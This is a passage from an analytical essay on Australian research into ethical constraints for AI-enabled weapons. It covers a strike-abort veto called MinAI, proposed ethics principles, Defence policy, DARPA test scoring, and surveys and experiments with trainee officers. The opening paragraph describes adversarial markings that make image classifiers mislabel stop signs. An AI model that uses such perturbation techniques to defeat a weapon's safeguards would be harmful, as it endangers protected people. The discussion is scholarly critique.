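The most technical objection is that people can fool a neural network by altering an image in ways a human would hardly notice. A weapon might then miss a real red cross or detect one that no person can see. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear on stop signs, and a classifier labelled every one as a speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, who found that a detector recognised the same signs every time. That team blamed the first result on neatly cropped images, which a weapon would not have. This reply was already out of date, because in 2018 a group that included some of the first team had fooled detectors as well. Galliott and Scholz accepted that the problem needed more research and hoped that open code and data would help to fix it, although openness would also help attackers.

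These objections show that an army should not rely on MinAI to make up for taking less care in choosing targets, but none of them shows that adding MinAI would make a missile worse.

### Would a ban forbid MinAI?

Galliott and Scholz argued that a ban on AI in weapons might prevent MinAI. In 2017 Australian AI researchers had asked the prime minister to take a stand against "weaponizing AI", and Galliott and Scholz took this as a call to keep all AI out of weapons. But the researchers said they feared machines would determine "who lives and dies". With MinAI, a person has already made that decision, and the machine can only spare someone.

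A guided missile with MinAI doesn't select its own targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the "standard view". It would also fall outside the text that the CCW's experts agreed on in September 2026 if its user chose the specific target and the timing. *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, 2022) defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, but calls MinAI a type of autonomous weapon.

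They have a better argument about enforcement. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a weapon was autonomous unless its owner gave them a lot of technical access, and civilian software is easy to adapt. Code that recognises an ambulance is similar to code that recognises a tank. These problems would make any ban difficult to verify, but they give states no reason to prohibit a veto. States could ban weapons that choose their own targets and require MinAI in the rest.

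### The eleven principles

Galliott and his co-authors proposed eleven principles in place of a ban, adapting them from codes for civilian AI and from the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). By July 2022, Massimiliano Cappuccio, a philosopher of cognition, was deputy director of the VDST group, so the group still existed at least in name. Galliott and Wyatt had moved to the Defence Science and Technology Group, the military's research agency.

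| Principle | Could someone test it in a product? |
|---|---|
| 1. Socially accepted and politically legitimised | No. It depends on public opinion and politics |
| 2. Compliant with national law | Partly, against specific rules such as those for airspace |
| 3. Interoperable with allies' systems and recognisable to them | Yes, in joint exercises |
| 4. Justified and explainable | Partly. Testers can check the records, but not whether a war is just |
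| 5. Under human control, with people accountable | Partly. Testers can check who is able to stop it |
| 6. Certified safe and secure | Yes, once there is a standard |
| 7. Ethical by design | No, but auditors can inspect the design process |
| 8. Free of unjust bias | Yes, by comparing error rates between groups |
| 9. Good for military personnel | Only by studying its users over time |
| 10. Sensitive to the environment | Partly, for example by testing whether it recognises protected cultural sites |
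| 11. Ready for malfunctions | Yes, by causing faults on purpose |

Principles 3, 6, 8 and 11 are the easiest to turn into tests. For Principle 11, engineers could disconnect a sensor and check that the weapon shuts itself down. The researchers mention a 2007 accident in which a malfunctioning Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers. A weapon could pass all these tests and still be used in an unjust war, which is why the researchers call the principles necessary but not sufficient.

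Principle 5 is less strict than its name suggests, because it doesn't require a person to approve or even supervise each attack. But it does correct the suggestion in Galliott's book that people and machines share responsibility. The 2022 article rejects blaming a machine and holds commanders and developers accountable for the risks they take.

Galliott and colleagues then argue that MinAI satisfies the principles. They go through ten of the eleven but omit bias, which is strange for a system that depends on image recognition. A detector might recognise red crosses better than red crescents, or miss a surrender by someone whose clothes or gestures were rare in its training data. They also write that MinAI would take part only in justified uses. This doesn't follow from its design, since it would not stop an attack on a village that displayed no emblem. In the next paragraph they concede that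 using MinAI would not always be ethical.

To enforce the limits, they want independent experts to audit the weapons, mostly in secret. They take encouragement from Google's AI ethics board, which collapsed after about a week amid a public row over its members. The row shows that outsiders can embarrass a company, but the board collapsed before it could oversee anything.

### Australian Defence's own guidance

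Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* came out of a workshop held in Canberra in mid-2019. The workshop for *A method for ethical AI in Defence* drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including Trusted Autonomous Systems, universities, arms companies and civil society groups. The report has five headings:

- responsibility: who is responsible for the AI
- governance: how people control it
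- trust: how people can come to trust it
- law: how to use it lawfully
- traceability: how to record its actions

These are divided into twenty topics, from supply chains to de-escalation. One is "protected symbols and surrender", according to Australian Defence Magazine. MinAI is meant to detect both.

The report offers three tools, which iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* describes as a checklist, a matrix for listing risks and their remedies, and a legal and ethical plan for contractors to complete. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report that February and presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy. The checklist was still under internal review at the time.

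The report has documented links to people around the VDST group. Scholz and Devitt were two of its four authors, and Devitt's chapter in the Oxford volume cites Scholz and Galliott on protecting civilians. These links don't show that MinAI influenced the report. Armies already have a legal duty to respect the red cross, and a workshop on military AI would probably have discussed it anyway.

Researchers have since applied the method to two systems. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* deals with a tactical command system that was still only an idea. In *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), including Scholz, Devitt and Liivoja, studied Athena AI, which identifies civilians and protected objects and shows them to decision-makers. Athena AI does a similar job to MinAI, but before anyone has ordered a strike, and it leaves the veto to a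 person.

The Australian Department of Defence sets out its current rules on AI in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which was online by March 2026. Defence commits to using AI lawfully, following five principles, and applying controls in proportion to the risk. Under the principles, AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure, and its designers must guard against unintended bias and harm. A named "Accountable Officer" is responsible for a system at each stage of its life and must document the handover to the next officer. Staff who work on AI for weapons must seek legal advice about an Article 36 review as early as possible.

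The officer also chooses how people will control the system, with options including human approval, human supervision and machines working with other machines. Defence therefore has no general rule that a person must approve each attack, though Galliott told Computerworld in 2019 that keeping a human in the loop was its unwritten policy. The written policy contains nothing about MinAI or protected emblems, and its list of related government documents omits *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. Defence credits the government's general AI ethics framework instead, so it is unclear whether anyone still has to use the 2021 checklist.

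### Measuring ethical readiness

Baker's project for DARPA is about testing weapons rather than restraining them. ASU News announced it in January 2025 in *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. Baker leads the project, called Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems, with engineers and lawyers from UNSW and a team from Arizona State University. They want to quantify how ethically difficult a task is and how well an autonomous system handles it. According to UNSW, Baker said that earlier discussion had stayed "at a level of generality".

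The contract is one of seven in a programme named ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer. DARPA (2024) stressed that the programme builds no weapons, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". ASIMOV was to last 24 months in two phases, according to *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, so it should be close to finishing. No known publication reports results under the name of Baker's project.

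One paper from the campus may be related. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, had US Defense Department money through UNSW, but mention neither ASIMOV nor Baker. They ask how a computer running thousands of simulated battles should weigh one value against another when no person is available to decide each time. Their answer is to look at how much each score varies between situations. In their example, a weapon gets scores for protecting its own force and for proportionality in two scenarios:

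| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

They convert each column's variances into shares. Force protection, for example, has 74 per cent of its variance in scenario 1 and 26 per cent in scenario 2. Their first method gives more weight to values whose variance is spread more evenly across the scenarios. Force protection gets a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and scenario 1 scores higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another method, which compares the shares with an expert's prior estimates, gives proportionality a weight of 0.93, and scenario 2 scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

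Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters. But their formula gives a value more weight the further the expert's estimate is from the simulation. If the expert's estimate for proportionality had matched the simulation exactly, proportionality would have had no weight. They also accept that casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then don't help distinguish the options. That is reasonable for ranking options, but not for deciding whether to fire at all, which they also suggest as a use.

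A team that includes researchers from Kitware, which holds another of the seven contracts, has got further with an actual test. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Pentagon's five principles down into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which becomes the drone's score if it passes. A group of tests gets the lowest score among those the drone passed, along with a confidence figure for the share it passed.

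The scoring can rate a worse run higher. Suppose a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. Its score is 30, with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails only the easiest test on the next run, its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. Diller and colleagues report both numbers for this reason, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse run. Much of what they call ethical difficulty is poor visibility from rain, fog or altitude, though they also vary the number of bystanders. In their trial, a simulated drone that searched for targets such as mobile radars scored poorly at holding back from marking targets near civilians.

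## What do trainee officers think of autonomous weapons, and does AI change their decisions to shoot?

In early 2019 the VDST group surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at ADFA about serving in a combat team with robots. Almost all were aged 18 to 24. Army cadets made up 45 per cent, Air Force cadets 33 per cent and Navy midshipmen 22 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt (2021) report in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* that 26.8 per cent were women, compared with 21.5 per cent of Australia's junior officers. They believed the survey was the largest of military personnel on the subject at the time. Their funders included the Australian Department of Defence, Trusted Autonomous Systems and the US Air Force's research office.

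The trainees said how willing they would be to deploy alongside four kinds of "potentially lethal" robot. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other figures that Galliott and Wyatt give.

| What the robot can do | Willing or somewhat willing | Unsure | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: a person controls every function | about 94% | about 3% | 3.3% |
| Level 2: a person controls it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions itself | about 87% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
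| Level 3: it makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% | about 17% | about 32% |
| Level 4: it sets and completes its own tasks anywhere, with no human input, and learns from its mistakes | – | – | about 47% |

### Was a majority unwilling?

About 47 per cent of respondents, weighted by the size of each service, were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy alongside the level 4 robot. The figures were 48.2 per cent for the Army, 50 per cent for the Air Force and 41.9 per cent for the Navy. Galliott and Wyatt concluded that a majority would not deploy alongside it, and The Canberra Times reported this as "most trainee officers", but these figures show no majority in any service or overall.

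The claim seems to hold only if unsure respondents are counted as unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt do something like this in a footnote about level 3, adding the unsure Army cadets to the unwilling ones to say that almost 52 per cent "expressed discomfort". Opponents of the level 4 robot probably still outnumbered supporters. If about as many people were unsure as at level 3, only about 36 per cent were willing.

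A bigger problem is that Galliott and Wyatt treat level 3 as semi-autonomous and only level 4 as a true autonomous weapon. A level 3 machine stays within a set area, but it decides how to use force without direct oversight, so it already seems to fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx anti-missile gun works much like this. The level 4 robot goes much further because it also chooses its own missions. The level 3 result is more relevant to the weapons that states are discussing, and a slim majority of trainees was willing at that level.

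Galliott and Wyatt criticised earlier pollsters for using emotive language, but their own phrase, "potentially lethal robots", is not entirely neutral either. Fifty-one trainees were unwilling or unsure even at level 1, although Australian soldiers already use remote-controlled gun turrets. The researchers took this as a sign that wording affects military respondents too.

### What the trainees cared about

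The trainees rated how much thirteen risks and ten benefits affected their views. Over 86 per cent rated the accuracy of targeting as important, 83 per cent safety and 75.5 per cent the loss of human control. Fewer, 59.4 per cent, gave that rating to accountability, which is central to the case for a ban, and another 29.1 per cent called it somewhat important. The risk most often rated "unimportant" was the effect on the values of the armed services.

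Between 83 and 89 per cent of respondents considered reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians an important benefit. Only 26.5 per cent said the same of lower costs, which military planners often use to justify these systems. Fewer than 12 per cent thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants.

Galliott and Wyatt called this last figure a "warning sign" and recommended more ethics training. It may be less alarming than it looks, because the trainees were rating reasons to work with robots, and an officer can respect a surrendering enemy without expecting a robot to help with that. But officers who see little benefit in sparing enemies may not welcome MinAI, which would abort a strike on people who are surrendering or badly wounded.

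In a 2021 article on design, Galliott and Wyatt used the survey to ask what would make officers trust an autonomous weapon. They asked about features including ways to see who had authorised the robot's actions, what it planned to do, whether it had understood an order and how confident it was. Galliott's tank crew example concerned the last of these. They concluded that ease of use mattered less than reliable, transparent decisions and a real ability to monitor the machine.

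Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka sound more positive about the same survey in their Oxford volume chapter, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*. They argue that the cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This is compatible with the survey article, because the cadets' willingness depends so much on how autonomous the system is. The three also argue that armed forces have come to treat service more like an ordinary job, and warn that soldiers who rely on machines may lose their moral skills. A single survey of one group of cadets can't establish either trend.

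### What stated willingness can show

The survey is good evidence of what trainee officers at ADFA thought in 2019. The academy trains only around a thousand officers at a time, so the group reached a large share of them. The same people answered for all four robots, so differences between respondents can't explain the fall in support from level 2 to level 3. But seeing the four descriptions together may have exaggerated that fall by drawing attention to the loss of control.

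The survey is weaker evidence about what these people would do as officers. Armies don't usually ask lieutenants whether they are willing to deploy with particular equipment. Most of the trainees had never commanded anyone, and few could have worked with a machine like the one at level 4. Galliott and Wyatt argue that a reluctant platoon commander could still make a weapon useless, because soldiers would pick up the commander's distrust and leave the weapon behind. That is plausible, but they didn't survey the experienced sergeants who advise young officers, which they recommended as the next study. Willingness to use a weapon also doesn't settle whether it is ethical. Trainees might accept an indiscriminate weapon that kept them safe, or refuse a good one that they didn't understand.

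### How the public compares

Researchers had mostly asked civilians about autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt recount that over half of Americans opposed the weapons in a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In a 2015 online poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 67 per cent of respondents from several countries wanted a ban. Ipsos found that 59 per cent of Australians were opposed and a quarter were unsure, but it asked only the opponents for their reasons.

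These opinions are not very fixed. In 2016 Michael Horowitz found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27 per cent when he told them that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than remote-controlled ones. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in much the same way in all four countries, but the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. The ADFA trainees also put accuracy first, so they resemble civilians on this point. Soldiers are not always more enthusiastic than civilians. In the Netherlands, both groups were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators,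 according to *An Empirical Survey that Reveals Common Ground for the Ethical Debate* (2019).

In polls like these, people can call everything important. Boshuijzen-van Burken's design game gives players a budget, so they have to choose. She and her colleagues recruited 1,980 Australians for it in 2023. Before playing, 54 per cent said they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33 per cent said they didn't. That is almost the reverse of the Ipsos result. The questions were worded differently, and Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much opinion changed.

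In the game, 31 per cent of players left the mine-clearing submarine fully autonomous. Another 61 per cent made it ask permission only when it was less than 99 per cent certain, and 7 per cent wanted it to ask every time. For the drone that drops bombs, 28 per cent paid for human help with decisions, while 40 per cent paid for video recordings of the bombings and 39 per cent for an emergency communication system. Many players said human control mattered more for the drone because it could kill innocent people.

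The other 72 per cent may still have wanted a person involved in bombing decisions, because the budget covered only about a quarter of the available options. Players also read that the drone hit its intended target 98 per cent of the time, a rate nobody can promise for a real drone in a real city, and this made human help look like poor value.

### Testing decisions to shoot

MERLIN, the newer military ethics lab on the campus, studied what trainees do rather than what they say. Its researchers tested "vision AI", software that draws a box around an object and labels it, for example as a rifle or a vehicle. Optimists expect the labels to prevent mistakes, while pessimists expect soldiers to trust them too much, or to care less about mistakes they can blame on a machine. Both views assume soldiers will pay attention to the labels.

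Boshuijzen-van Burken and her colleagues ran a pilot at ADFA in 2023 with Athena AI, the commercial system that also recognises protected symbols. McLaughlin (2023), in *Gunning for an edge*, reports that participants worked through filmed scenes without the software on one day and with it on the next, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. The pilot suggested that the software's labels had some influence, and the researchers designed a more controlled experiment to test this.

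*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* describes the two rounds of experiments that Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran in 2024 with Australian Army funding. Each trainee played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. Trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. They were allowed to fire only after "a positive identification of hostile intent". In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a weapon and to spare everyone else.

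The researchers added the labels themselves, imitating Athena AI. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 new trainees. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

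| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, degraded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

The paper presents the figures for each label as results from the rifle and camera clips alone, but they average to the totals for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both series.

### Why the labels may have failed

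The trainees had good reason to ignore the labels, because half were wrong and following them was no better than guessing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that participants had learned beforehand that the labels might be inaccurate. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. A system with 95 per cent accuracy might well have changed their decisions, and the researchers suggest trying 80 per cent next time.

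The sample was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the degraded rifle and camera clips, the researchers' statistical model estimated a 69.6 per cent chance of correctly shooting a person in military clothes holding a rifle without a label, 87.3 per cent with an incorrect label and 90 per cent with a correct one. The effect of the labels was still not statistically significant.

The blurring may not be the only reason correct decisions fell between the rounds. A third of the second group had completed the university's military ethics course, compared with 57 per cent of the first, and more of the second group were in their second year.

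Another limitation of the simulated labels is that their mistakes did not depend on which objects were hard to recognise. The researchers chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. Real software might mistake that camera for a rifle, as the trainees did, so it would tend to fail when the trainees most needed help.

### Did the trainees hesitate?

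Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, with clear footage, trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. The researchers infer that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger, but these figures suggest the opposite.

About half the clips showed a weapon. If the researchers' reading were right, the overall score would be the average of the two figures, 82.5 per cent, and not 77.6. But the caption of their chart says it divides the results by what the participant decided. Read that way, 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9 per cent of the shots were. This gives the right total if trainees fired in 68 per cent of the clips:

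0.68 × 68.9 + 0.32 × 96.1 ≈ 77.6

The 54 trainees made 648 decisions, of which about 145 were wrong. On this reading, roughly 137 of the mistakes were shots at unarmed people and about eight were failures to shoot an armed person. The second round was similar, with about 86 wrongful shots among 99 mistakes.

The researchers' model is consistent with this. When the footage was clear and the label was incorrect, it estimated a 93.69 per cent chance of a correct decision if a person in military clothes carried the rifle, and 32.14 per cent if the same person carried the camera. Trainees would therefore shoot about two-thirds of the people with cameras, or about four-fifths if the footage was degraded. The shorter article by Dobos and colleagues doesn't repeat the claim about hesitation.

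The camera's strange shape explains much of this, since trainees did far better with the phone. But by the model's estimate, they would still shoot about a quarter of the people holding phones in the degraded clips. The set-up may also have encouraged them to shoot, because nobody got hurt when they were wrong and shooting ended a clip that some of them found too slow. So we can't tell from these results how often the same people would shoot a civilian in war.

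Still, the mistake matters because officers who hesitate need practice in acting on what they see, and those who shoot too readily in doubting it. The trainees in this experiment remained very confident even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the degraded footage than with the clear footage.

After the team presented its findings at a Defence ethics workshop in October 2025, The Forge, a Defence education website, reported that AI tools have little effect in simple situations "where human judgment is already confident". That is accurate, but the trainees' confident judgement was often wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless argue that the trainees' preference for their own judgement makes it more important to keep a human in the loop. But a human can only correct a machine's mistakes by noticing something the machine missed, and many trainees did not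 notice that the person was unarmed.
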